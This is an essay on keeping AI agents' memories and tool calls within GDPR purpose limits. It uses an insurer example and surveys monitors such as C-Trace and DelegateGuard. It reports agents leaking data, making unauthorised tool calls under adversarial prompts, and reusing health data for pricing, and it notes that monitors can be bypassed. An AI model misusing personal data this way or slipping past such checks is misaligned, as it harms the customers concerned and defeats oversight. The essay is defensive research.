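Meta has tried to enforce purpose limits with information-flow control on a very large scale. According to Meta (2024), it previously relied on checks at individual points in its code and on lists of who could open each dataset. Engineers had to keep auditing the checks as the code changed, and the access lists required a separate dataset for each purpose. Neither method scaled to dozens of systems and millions of datasets.

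Its replacement, Policy Zones, attaches an annotation such as MESSAGING_DATA to a dataset and requires anything derived from it to be at least as restricted. In Meta's (2025) example, the company logs when messages were delivered but not their contents. A daily count of messages per user, calculated from that log, must carry the same annotation. Before a query runs, the software collects the purpose limits of all the source datasets and blocks the query if its purpose violates any of them.

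When Policy Zones flags a data flow, engineers can annotate the destination, block the flow, or reclassify it as permitted if the restricted data isn't really used or passed on. Reclassification is Meta's form of controlled release. The company needed it because even an incidental read of restricted data would otherwise restrict every dataset derived from it.

Policy Zones analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. Building it took years, and applying one complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes lineage graphs at Meta that process billions of connections. These systems show that a company can run purpose checks on derived data at scale, but Meta's descriptions give no rates for wrong annotations or mistaken reclassifications, so they don't establish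 how often the checks are right.

The method also suits databases better than agents. Most processing in Meta's data warehouse is written in SQL, a query language in which the code names the tables a job reads and writes, so a parser can work out the flow before the job starts. An agent decides what to read as it goes, and its notes are free text.

One of Meta's design changes would help the insurer. Meta's early annotations both described the data and set the rules for using it, and they conflicted when engineers merged data under several requirements. Meta then limited the annotations to describing the data and listed the permitted purposes in a central configuration. With this design, if the insurer's lawyers decided that M1 should no longer be available for fraud checks, they could change one rule. A record derived from M1 would keep the old permission if it stored only a fixed list of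 purposes, but its label could be recalculated if it stored the identities of its sources.

### When harmless records reveal something together

The intersection rule works only if a combination is no more sensitive than its most restricted part, which isn't always true. Suppose the customer says on a sales call that she can't talk on Tuesday because she has an appointment at Elm House. The label on this record allows its use for renewal pricing and marketing. Later the agent learns from a public web page that Elm House is an epilepsy clinic, and labels that record for all purposes. Together the two records reveal that she is attending an epilepsy clinic. The intersection rule allows this health information to be used in marketing, even though both original labels were reasonable.

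*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark that measures this problem with 288 synthetic cases, each spread over several sessions. The full history reveals a sensitive relation that no single session reveals, such as the fact that a person attends a particular service at a particular place on a particular date. The agent then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the relation, such as writing a packing list for the next appointment.

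Six memory systems each processed the sessions in order and retrieved up to five items for the task. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers and was instructed not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. Each case had three trials and counted as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the service, place and date and linked them to the right person.

| What the model received | Cases disclosed from retrieved items | Cases disclosed from the whole memory store | Trials in which retrieved items contained all three facts |
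|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 14.9% | 100% |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 14.2% | 100% |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 14.6% | 64.8% |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 17.7% | 81.5% |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 13.9% | 98.4% |
| LangMem | 5.9% | 6.6% | 60.2% |

The model disclosed the relation in 22.9% of cases when it had the full conversations in its context, and never when it had no history. Memory systems reduced disclosure, partly by losing information. Of these systems, LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but the items it retrieved contained all three facts in only 60.2% of trials.

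Rewriting can also make a relation easier to state. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed a relation with A-Mem, it hadn't done so with the original conversations. Some of this could be random variation between answers, but testing an agent on the original conversations wouldn't find every disclosure.

The rates are specific to difficult, invented cases. Yang and colleagues used models to judge the answers and haven't yet checked those judgements systematically with people. But when they repeated the test with seven models of up to 31 billion parameters, every memory system produced some disclosures with every model.

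### Why labels fixed at storage miss this

The agent may store the appointment at Elm House before it reads the web page that makes the record sensitive. Checking every combination of records in advance would be impractical, since 100 records contain 161,700 different groups of three, and the records that matter may not exist yet.

If the agent writes the combination to memory, the software can classify the new record again and tighten its label:

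$$L(d) = K(d) \cap \bigcap_i L(m_i)$$

Here $K(d)$ is the set of purposes the insurer permits for the kind of information in $d$. A classifier that recognised the note about the clinic as health data could remove marketing from the note's label, even though both sources allowed marketing.

This doesn't help if the model combines the records only while writing an answer. Of the 168 disclosures from retrieved items across the six systems, 95 came from the one-third of cases designed to keep the facts in separate records. In such cases there may be no derived record to label. The software would have to check the answer before sending it or examine the retrieved records as a group, which is at least feasible because there are only a few.

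Yang and colleagues also tested whether the connections between records matter. They replaced shared names and identifiers with different labels in each statement, then looked only at the 207 cases where the service, place and date were all still visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for MemGPT. The model had the same facts but more trouble linking them to one person. It also did worse on ordinary tasks that needed those links, and refused more often.

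Other remedies had drawbacks too. Giving the model only the first retrieved record eliminated disclosures but lowered A-Mem's task completion from 20.1% to 13.2%. A stronger privacy instruction roughly halved disclosure for MemGPT, from 11.1% to 5.9%, but made almost no difference for A-Mem. The most effective remedy was a second model that was given the task's permissions and removed anything else from the answer, which reduced disclosure to zero for A-Mem and 0.3% for MemGPT. For the insurer, such a filter would catch a cruise offer that mentioned the clinic, but it would miss an offer where information about the clinic had only influenced the choice of cruise.

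### Deleting a source

Deleting a source doesn't delete what the agent made from it. If the insurer deletes M1 because nobody can reopen the claim anymore, the merged note still includes the fact that the customer takes epilepsy medication, and the "higher medical risk" record still reflects it.

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, an agent repeatedly developed new skills from its earlier ones, some of them harmful. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all, even with an ideal method for identifying those skills. The experiment concerned skills, not personal facts, but a wrong or unlawfully kept fact could persist through summaries in the same way.

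With a complete lineage graph, the insurer can find every record that came from M1, including summaries of summaries, and delete it or rebuild it from the remaining sources. Rebuilding the merged note from M2 would leave only the address, labelled for claims and renewal pricing as M2 is. The software must rewrite the note itself, because if it only removed M1 from the list of sources, the medication would stay in the text and become available for pricing.

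For the same reason, the insurer shouldn't delete M1's label until it has dealt with the descendants. A program that looks up a missing source and finds no restrictions might conclude that there are none. It should refuse access instead. Derived records also need deletion dates, and the cautious choice is the earliest date among their sources:

$$\text{expiry}(d) = \min_i \, \text{expiry}(m_i)$$

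The merged note would then expire with M1, and the insurer wouldn't have to search for it later.

Copies can also exist outside memory records, because the server running a model can save time by keeping intermediate results from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the software removed the text from the agent's next request. In 25 of 63 cases, results left on the server still changed a decision that the discarded text shouldn't have affected. Clearing and rebuilding those results fixed every case. An insurer that deletes M1 during a session should also end the session or clear the server's stored results.

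Deletion can't undo what the agent has already done with the information. If the agent used M1 to raise the customer's renewal price from €200 to €280, deleting every record derived from M1 would leave the price at €280 until someone recalculated it.

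## Checking tool calls against declared purposes

A retrieval filter can keep M1, the record of the customer's epilepsy medication, out of a renewal quote only if the agent has no other way to find it. While pricing the renewal (T2), the insurer's agent could use a tool to query the claims database and read about the medication there. Tools can also send out details that nobody meant to share, such as in an email to a hospital or a request to a cruise line. *AgentRaft* (2026), a system for detecting such leaks, describes how an agent can fetch a file with one tool and pass more of it to another tool than the user intended. The insurer therefore has to check the purpose of each tool call as well as each retrieval.

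### Permission to use a tool

Access control normally works through a credential that lists the tools a program may use. The agent needs the claims database to reopen a claim (T1), so its credential must include that database, but the same credential also lets the agent use the database when pricing a renewal. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may both read and export records. If a user asks only for a summary of recent records, the credential still permits an export, even though the request doesn't justify one.

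An agent can access data lawfully and then act unlawfully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore puts the check at the tool call, where software can still stop an agent that has read the data from sending a message or moving money. The software can allow the call, refuse it or refer it to a person, and it records each decision.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that writing the limits into the model's instructions, though simpler, is unreliable. On 200 adversarial tasks, three models made unauthorised calls at rates between 4% and 37% when only the prompt restricted them. A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, eliminated these calls by hiding forbidden tools and checking every request. It added less than two milliseconds per request.

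### How C-Trace works

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that checks four GDPR rules while an agent is running. C-Trace records the run as a trace of events, $\tau = e_1 e_2 \ldots e_n$, where each event is a user message, agent message, tool call, tool result, consent or erasure request.

The monitor adds two annotations to each event. $C(e)$ is the set of data categories the event carries, such as an email address or health data. An extractor finds these by searching the text for patterns. $\Pi(e)$ is the set of purposes the event serves. The monitor takes these mainly from a table that someone writes in advance. In one of the test cases, an online shop, the table assigns the refund tool to "support", the ordering tool to "sales" and the marketing email tool to "marketing". If the user names another purpose in the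 request, the monitor adds it to $\Pi(e)$.

A further table lists the data each purpose needs. Combined, the insurer's tables might look like this:

| Tool | Purpose | Data the purpose needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claims database | Claims | Contact details, health, invoices |
| Pricing engine | Renewal pricing | Contact details, age, destination |
| Offer mailer | Marketing | Contact details |
| Fraud register | Fraud checks | Contact details, invoices |

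C-Trace then applies four predicates, which are conditions that every event must meet. The consent predicate is

$$\forall i,\; c \in C(e_i),\; \pi \in \Pi(e_i):\quad \pi \notin \text{LegInt} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i:\; e_j = \text{Consent}(\pi)$$

If an event processes personal data for a purpose, the person must already have consented to that purpose. The exception, LegInt, covers purposes for which the company relies on its legitimate interests, another legal basis in the GDPR. Only the application's own opt-in record can create a consent event. If a user writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday, the monitor treats her message as ordinary text.

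The purpose predicate requires every purpose to be in $D$, the set the company has declared:

$$\forall i,\; \pi \in \Pi(e_i):\quad \pi \in D$$

The minimisation predicate requires at least one of a tool call's purposes to need each category of data in the call:

$$\forall i:\quad e_i = \text{ToolCall} \;\Rightarrow\; C(e_i) \subseteq \bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi(e_i)} \text{necessary}(\pi)$$

Under the erasure predicate, no event may disclose a person's identifier $s$ after that person has asked for erasure:

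$$\forall i,\; j > i:\quad e_i = \text{Erasure}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{discloses}(e_j, s)$$

If an event passes all four checks, the monitor forwards it. Otherwise it blocks the event, or removes the unnecessary data and checks it again. The checks take a median of 1.8 microseconds per event. Kahani and colleagues also wrote the rules in two other languages that standard auditing software can run, and all the versions produced the same verdicts on the traces they compared.

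### What the tests found

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline's customer service agent, an agent that works with clinical records, and one that checks the identity of new bank customers. They based the first three on published examples and wrote the fourth themselves. The bank agent processes data under a legal obligation, and the others rely on consent.

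Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to provoke violations, 100 for each predicate. A program generated half of them by rewording sample requests, and the other half began with text from public collections of adversarial prompts. Each agent also went through 100 harmless dialogues, half of which looked suspicious because the user volunteered sensitive information.

All four agents used gpt-4o-mini, and the researchers set them up never to refuse a request. This was sensible, because otherwise the monitor would have got credit for the model's refusals. The results therefore measure the monitor and don't show how often an ordinary assistant would break the rules. Without the monitor, the agents used data for an undeclared purpose in 49% to 73% of the dialogues designed to make them do so.

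With perfect data extraction, C-Trace let no violations through and blocked no harmless dialogues. This mainly confirms that the rules work as written. The researchers then made the extractor miss some categories, and in a separate test made it add wrong ones. The table gives the worst result for any agent and type of attack:

| Error rate | Violations missed when categories were missing | False alarms when categories were added |
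|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

Kahani and colleagues consider a 10% error rate realistic, but it may be optimistic for a pattern-based extractor. Li and Xu (2026) built a similar classifier for tool calls in *ToolMinimize*, and it detected only 43% to 70% of sensitive items, depending on the category. Adding a language-processing tool raised the lowest figure to 74%. An insurer using C-Trace should measure the error rate on its own customers' messages before relying on the 10% row.

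The comparison with simpler filters is more encouraging. Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal data, stopped much of the unnecessary data collection. But it let through nearly all the consent violations, because it examines each message separately and can't check whether the person consented earlier.

The researchers also had gpt-4o-mini judge 251 of the violations using only the text of the GDPR. It agreed with their test's verdict in 88% of cases, with 91% agreement on purpose limitation and 71% on consent. They attribute the lower consent figure to real ambiguity about when reusing a support channel requires consent.

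### What the purpose predicate misses

Suppose the customer asks for a renewal quote and the agent looks up her old claim. The table assigns the claims database to "claims", a declared purpose that needs health data. The monitor may add "renewal pricing" because she asked for a quote, but the insurer has declared that purpose too. The minimisation predicate still allows the health data because claims need it. If the insurer relies on legitimate interests for both purposes, the consent predicate doesn't apply. C-Trace would therefore let M1 into the pricing task.

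The next call might fail, since the insurer's table doesn't list health data for the pricing engine. But if the insurer asked about medical conditions on its renewal form, it would have to add health data to the pricing engine's row. The monitor then couldn't distinguish an answer on the form from a detail in an old claim, because neither annotation records why the insurer collected the data. The purpose predicate checks whether the company declared a purpose and uses none of the compatibility factors in Article 6(4).

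The experiments provide little evidence about this predicate, because when the researchers removed it, the consent predicate caught most of the violations. Purpose attacks then succeeded in 0% of dialogues with the shopping agent, 1% with the airline agent, 9% with the bank agent and 19% with the clinical agent.

Under these formulas, the two predicates overlap because a person will hardly ever have consented to a purpose the company never declared. The consent predicate therefore blocks an event with an undeclared purpose if it carries any personal data. The test with extraction errors doesn't help either. C-Trace missed no purpose attacks at any error rate, but the errors affected only data categories.

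A wrong purpose would usually come from the table, which works best if each tool has a single use. An ordinary email tool could serve claims, pricing and marketing, so the shop has one tool for service notifications and another for marketing. But if the insurer's agent added a cruise offer to a service notification on its own initiative, the table would still label the message as service.

The insurer could take the purpose from the task instead of the tool, and add a fifth predicate:

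$$\forall i,\; m \in \text{sources}(e_i):\quad \Pi(e_i) \subseteq L(m)$$

Here $\text{sources}(e_i)$ is the set of records that the call reads or takes its contents from, and $L(m)$ is the purpose label of record $m$. M1 could then never enter a pricing call, regardless of what the pricing engine is allowed to receive. The software would need information-flow control to trace each value to its source. Some existing monitors do part of this. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, ToolFence, that checks where sensitive values in a tool call come from.

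### Permissions for a single request

Zhu and Wang's system replaces the standing table with a short-lived certificate for each request. The certificate identifies the user and session and lists the kinds of action the request justifies, such as reading, summarising or exporting. It also limits which records the agent may touch and what effects its actions may have. Permissions come only from the user's authenticated message, so an instruction hidden in an email attachment or an old memory shouldn't add any. In the full design, the certificate expires after a set time, after a set number of turns or when the action is complete.

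The system first hides every tool the certificate doesn't cover. It then checks each call:

$$\text{Class}(t) \subseteq I^{+} \;\wedge\; \text{Class}(t) \cap I^{-} = \varnothing \;\wedge\; B_R(x) \;\wedge\; B_E(\hat{e})$$

The kind of action that tool $t$ performs must be among the allowed kinds $I^+$ and not among the forbidden kinds $I^-$. The contents of the call, $x$, must stay within the limits on records, and the call's estimated effect, $\hat{e}$, must stay within the limits on effects. If the insurer's customer asked what happened to her March claim, the certificate could allow the agent to read that claim and nothing else. A question about her renewal would need a new certificate.

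Zhu and Wang tested this with three open-weight models, which wrote both the certificates and the plans. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system carried out no unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts that a person might later approve. In 108 harmless trials, the agent completed no tasks without review and produced 36 drafts for approval. Most of the other harmless trials failed because the model wrote an invalid call.

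The models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right limits on records only 18% to 58% of the time. Zhu and Wang rescored the same runs with stricter checks on those limits, which cut unsafe drafts from 40 to 0 but also cut useful drafts from 36 to 15. They had written the stricter checks after seeing the failures, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks. Stronger models would probably write better certificates.

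Even an accurate certificate would only partly limit purpose, because it describes actions and not the reasons for them. "Read this customer's records" could be for a claim or a renewal. Limiting the certificate to one claim number would help, but it wouldn't control what happens to M1 after the agent reads it. Zhu and Wang call the certificate "purpose-like" and acknowledge that it doesn't prove that later uses of the data satisfy a privacy purpose.

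*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a more formal permission, which a company signs digitally like a power of attorney. A proxy checks each call against this mandate without using a language model. The proxy also copies the mandate's declared purpose into every log entry to support a later GDPR analysis. This would help the insurer show an auditor what its agent was supposed to be doing, but the insurer couldn't tell from the declared purpose whether the agent did something else. The system is still being built and has no test results.

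### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose the customer asks about her claim and then about her renewal in the same session. The agent reads M1 to answer the first question, then calls the pricing engine with a "risk adjustment" of 40% to answer the second. This call contains no health data, so a monitor that checks only the call's contents would allow it.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, provide a framework for rules that can catch this. They define a policy as a function

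$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is the path of steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break rule $j$. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action.

Their examples show which rules need the path:

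| Rule | Needs earlier steps? | Needs the shared record? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's registration states a purpose, an owner and a risk level | No | No |
| The agent runs only during permitted hours | No | No |
| A check for personal data comes before any use of it | Yes | No |
| A person approves before a high-risk agent acts externally | Yes | No |
| The agent can't send data out after reading highly sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
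| The agent can't use data from both sides of an information barrier | Yes | Yes |

The rule that mentions purpose needs no history because it checks only that someone has filled in the purpose field, so "Assisting our customers" would pass. The information barrier is more useful to the insurer. It could put health data from claims on one side and pricing on the other, so that reading M1 would block any call to the pricing engine for the rest of the task. The barrier doesn't need to detect whether M1 influenced a price, so it would block some quotes that M1 didn't influence, but the insurer could produce those in a new session.

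C-Trace also keeps a full history, but only its consent and erasure predicates use it. Its purpose and minimisation predicates check one event at a time, so they would miss the risk adjustment.

Combining many rules creates a difficulty of its own. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one rule as

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \big(1 - \pi_j\big)$$

If ten rules each give a probability of 5%, the combined probability is about 40%, which might be enough to block an action that no single rule would block. The formula also treats the rules as independent, and nobody yet has the data to show that such probabilities are accurate. For a purpose limit, a yes-or-no decision would be easier to defend to a regulator. The framework is conceptual and has no experiments.

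A history is useful only if it is complete. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that these methods work when the monitor observes the relevant calls. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact the pricing engine without going through the monitor.

### Checking outgoing data

Some of the agent's calls send data to other companies, where the insurer has much less control over it. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie proposes a gate that checks, before data leaves, whether the use is compatible with the declared purpose, whether each field is necessary for that purpose, and whether the destination and its region are permitted. The gate can allow the call, remove some fields, or block the call with an explanation.

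In one example, a travel assistant books a hotel for the purpose "trip planning". The rule for that purpose and hotel service allows the city, dates and room type, and requires the gate to remove a passport number. The gate blocks the call if it contains any other field or if its destination is outside the EU. It also blocks any call for which no rule covers that combination of purpose and destination.

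Navaie's sample code checks compatibility by looking up whether somebody has written a rule allowing the use. This gives the insurer's lawyers a sensible place to record their decisions. But the rule depends on the current purpose, not the purpose for which the data was collected. A rule that let the agent send health details to a medical underwriter for renewal pricing would allow it to send M1 as well as the answers from the renewal form.

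Navaie also suggests saving time by remembering approvals for each combination of purpose and destination. The insurer would need to include the request's fields in that combination, or the gate might reuse a harmless request's approval for one that contains a diagnosis. His article is an opinion piece without tests, though he recommends running the gate in the background to measure its mistakes before letting it block anything.

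Li and Xu's measurements suggest that such a gate would have many unnecessary disclosures to catch. They gave three older models, including GPT-4o, 20 everyday tasks. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. With explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% still did. In one of their examples, an agent asks a weather service for the forecast at a named cancer hospital, although the city would have been enough.

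Their software rewrites calls instead of only allowing or blocking them. It scores each call as

$$PC = \sum_j S(p_j) \cdot E(f) \cdot N(p_j, f)$$

where $S$ is the sensitivity of each item, $E$ reflects how far the company trusts the service receiving it, and $N$ is 0 if the service needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. The hospital's name, street and postcode score $4 + 3 + 3 = 10$. Replacing them with "New York, NY" reduces the score to 0, and the forecast still works. On 307 calls, rewriting reduced the total score by 81% to 92% while keeping every call valid.

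This is better than blocking because the agent can finish its task. But "needed" here means needed by the tool, so if a pricing engine has a required field for medical conditions, the software would treat M1 as necessary and leave it in.

A gate also can't control what the recipient does with the data. Navaie recommends keeping a record of each company's legal role at every stage of a task. A payment firm that only follows the insurer's instructions is a processor, while a booking site that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that stage. Before the insurer's agent sends a customer's details to such a site, the insurer needs to consider the site's purposes.

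### Handing work to another agent

The insurer's agent might ask another agent to translate a hospital invoice. Li and Xu note that agents typically pass on the whole conversation when they delegate, so the translator could also receive M1 and M3 (the sister's pregnancy). The translator may have its own tools and may pass both items on again.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, limit this with a grant that can only become narrower. Each grant names its holder, a purpose, the permitted types of data, operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. An agent can give another agent a new grant only if

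$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d$$

Here $p$ is the purpose, $L$ the data types, $O$ the operations, $S$ the destinations and $d$ the number of delegations remaining. A prime marks the new grant's values. Purposes are written as paths, so "claims/translate" falls within "claims". The translation agent could receive the invoice for "claims/translate", but the claims agent couldn't create a grant for "pricing". A compatible use in another branch, such as a fraud check, would need a separate grant from the trusted software that issues grants. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant made from it.

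Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 90 conversations, half of which contained an attack. Without protection, 38 of the 45 attacks leaked data. With DelegateGuard, nine did, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks.

All nine leaks went through public comments that the agents had to write on computer code as part of their work. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check can prevent such leaks without examining the content of messages. If a check that doesn't examine content allows a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also allow a message containing secrets with the same declared purpose and labels. The insurer has the same problem whenever its agent may write freely to a hospital, so it would also need to check the text of those emails.

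The protection also depends on what the original grant allows. In another test, adding one unnecessary external destination to the grant let 30 of 45 attacks succeed, even though the monitor worked as designed.

Delegation is even harder when different companies build the agents. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tests a way to pass signed permissions along a chain of agents, and lists the lack of "semantic scope attenuation" as a remaining gap. The signatures can show that a permission came down the chain, but not that each new task is a narrower version of the one before.

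Agents also get information from other agents. Suppose the insurer had separate agents for claims and pricing, and the pricing agent asked the claims agent whether the customer was a high medical risk. The answer "yes" would contain no medication or diagnosis. Kaptein and colleagues consider how much of an agent's history should accompany its answer an open problem, but they suggest including at least the highest sensitivity level the agent reached and any information barriers it triggered. The insurer's software could then stop the pricing agent from using the "yes". Otherwise, the pricing agent could raise the price from €200 to €280, and every call in its own log would look permitted.

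## Reuse by the company that runs the agent

The insurer's labels, filters and tool checks restrict its agent but not the insurer itself. In a few seconds, an administrator could add "renewal pricing" to the label of M1, the record of the customer's epilepsy medication. An analyst could also query the memory database directly.

A company has several reasons to want its agent's memories for something other than the agent's tasks:

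| Reuse | What happens to M1 | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | It becomes one of many examples that shape the model | Hardly, short of retraining |
| Advertising | It affects which offers the customer sees | Only for future offers |
| Product analysis | It adds one to a count, such as claims that mention medication | Rarely necessary if nobody can trace the count to her |
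| Security | Staff or software read it while looking for an attack | The company can delete any copies it made |

Each of these changes the purpose, so the insurer would have to weigh the compatibility factors. The case for security and product analysis is stronger than the case for advertising. The Court of Justice accepted a close link between Digi's contracts and its error tests, and a count doesn't lead to a decision about one customer. The case for advertising is as weak here as it was when the agent did it.

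Training is different because it moves information from a record the company can find and delete into what Loomba and Leong call the opaque contents of a trained model. The model also has no purpose labels. If the insurer trained a model on both M1 and M4 (the preference for calls after six) and treated it as a derived record, the intersection rule would leave the model with no permitted purpose. That is too strict if the model learned from M1 only how to write a polite email about a claim. But to make an exception, someone would have to establish what the model had learned, which is much harder than reading a two-line note, so leaving M1 out of the training data is easier.

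### Who is responsible for a personal agent

The insurer is the controller for its own agent because it decides why and how the agent processes data. The supplier of the language model is normally a processor, which may act only on the insurer's documented instructions. If the supplier decides to train its own models on the insurer's prompts, Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes it a controller for that processing. According to Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*, the Spanish authority wants controllers to identify the third parties involved in each system and record their data protection roles.

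A consumer's own assistant is harder to classify. Suppose the insurer's customer connects one to her email and asks it to find her sister's flight details. She decides why the assistant reads her sister's messages, as a controller would, but Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts people whose processing is part of a "purely personal or household activity", and recital 18 gives correspondence as an example. She almost certainly doesn't need a legal basis for the search or have to send her sister a privacy notice.

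In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a woman who had published details about fellow church volunteers on the open internet. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that filmed the street. Both cases predate the GDPR, but the earlier law worded the exemption in nearly the same way. By analogy, the exemption probably wouldn't cover a personal agent that posted guests' details on a public page or managed the clients of a freelance business.

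Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for personal activities. The exemption therefore covers the customer but not the company that runs her assistant. If that company decides what the assistant remembers, how long to keep those memories and whether to train on them, it is a controller for those decisions.

The company's role in the search itself is less clear. It is hard to call the company a processor following the user's instructions, because a processor acts for a controller and the GDPR doesn't apply to her. Regulators have given little help with this, and the AEPD expressly excludes domestic use from its guidance.

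The sister has the least control, since she may not know that software read her email. A controller that gets personal data from someone other than the person it describes must normally inform that person, but Article 14 makes exceptions, including where this would take disproportionate effort. She can ask the company to send her a copy of her data or to delete the data, but first she has to find out which assistant her family uses.

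Even users may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it is stored or which controller to ask about it, as France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its advisory council on AI and digital technology (CIANum) point out in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* dates the note to 20 July 2026 and describes it as exploratory.

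### The Irish regulator and private messages

These gaps matter more now that companies have considered training on what personal agents read. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises a number of global technology companies for the whole EU, disclosed on 4 December that several of them had planned to train AI models on data from private message services (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The companies would have obtained the data through people's interactions with an agent or a similar personalised tool.

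After what the regulator calls extensive engagement, those companies gave "clear commitments" not to train on private communications. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and says it doesn't comply with the GDPR. It also says that people who, like the sister, write to someone with an agent are likely to know nothing about the agent or its access to their messages.

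This is a strong result for a few weeks of talks, and it came before the training took place. But the statement covers only training, so it doesn't settle whether a company may use the same messages for advertising or product analysis. It also contains no objection to agents reading email at a user's request.

Several companies have committed to the Data Protection Commission not to train on special category data, but discussions continue. The Commission says companies may not use such data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which leaves open when they could comply.

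The boundary of "private communications" is also unclear. If an assistant reads the sister's email and stores "sister is pregnant", the company holds a note of its own rather than a message. The statement doesn't mention memories, but training on them while excluding emails would defeat the purpose of the commitment. A cautious company would trace each memory to its source, as in the lineage systems, and exclude everything derived from a private message.

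The regulator didn't name the companies or publish their commitments. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes them as applying to training in Europe. The regulator reminded people that they can opt out of training and encouraged them to read companies' policies. That advice helps users, but the sister has no account with the assistant's provider, so she has no setting to change.

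The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards. noyb's *AI* argues that the change the member states backed in October 2026 creates "massive loopholes for AI". Such a change would make it harder for a regulator to object to training in general, but the case against using other people's private messages would still be strong.

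### Training and advertising policies

Most people's chats with assistants aren't private messages in this sense, and companies announced quite different policies for them in 2025 and early 2026.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask consumer users whether it could train on their new and resumed chats. It would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed, and for 30 days if they didn't. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and ads they saw. It excluded topics such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting, and the change didn't initially apply in the EU or the UK. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States. It promised that ads wouldn't influence answers, that it wouldn't sell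 users' data to advertisers, and that users could turn off ad personalisation.

A promise not to sell data limits who receives it, but purpose limitation also covers what the company itself does with it. If an assistant's provider picks a cruise ad because a user talked about her holidays, the cruise line may learn nothing about her, but the provider has still used the conversation for advertising. An audience filter would also miss this use, because it checks only who receives the data.

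Excluding sensitive topics would keep M1 out of Meta's ad targeting, but a chat about hiking boots could still affect ads even if the user only wanted help with a blister. Whether that use is incompatible with the original purpose depends partly on what the company told the user before the chat. Under Article 13(3), a controller must inform people before it uses their data for a further purpose. If the notice arrives years after the first chat, it is unclear whether the company may use the chats that came before it.

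CNIL and CIANum say that providers can improve their models by training on data their users supply, and that if only a few companies hold most of this data, their advantage grows. A company that voluntarily gives up this data may fall behind one that doesn't, which is a good argument for a rule that binds all providers.

### Logs as a second memory

Even a company that never trains on memories has another copy of much of the same information in its logs, which are records of what each software component did. The AEPD calls these logs a "shadow memory".

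If the insurer's agent uses the same language model for claims and marketing, the component that runs the model may log every prompt and answer in one place, even if the agent's claims and marketing memories are separate. M1, M3, the hospital invoice and the cruise offer would then be stored together without purpose labels. The AEPD describes such components as nodes that collect personal information from many kinds of processing, including data about people unrelated to any of that processing. It considers the risk greater if another company runs the model.

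Logs can also hold more copies of a text than the memory does, because an agent sends its context to the model again at each step. If M1 stays in the context for a task with 20 model calls, a full log contains 20 copies of it. The system deletes the agent's working context at the end of a process, as CNIL and CIANum describe, but the text may survive in the log, where the retrieval filter has no control over it.

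The insurer can't simply turn logging off, because it needs records to investigate errors and attacks and to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR. The AEPD notes that logs can make an agent's actions traceable and deter abuse, but can also turn into excessive surveillance of the employees who use the agent. It also lists the risk of logged information being used for other purposes, such as fine-tuning language models. The prompt log would be a very convenient source of training data.

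The AEPD proposes a selective "no log" policy for shared components. The language model's log would record only where a request came from and what type it was. If the insurer needs the prompts and answers, it would store them in a separate log for each processing activity, under that activity's own rules:

| | Shared model's log | Claims log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | "Request from claims; type: summary" | The prompt and the answer, including M1 |
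| Who can read it | Engineers | Staff who investigate claims problems |
| Useful for | Finding faults and unusual activity | Checking a particular decision |

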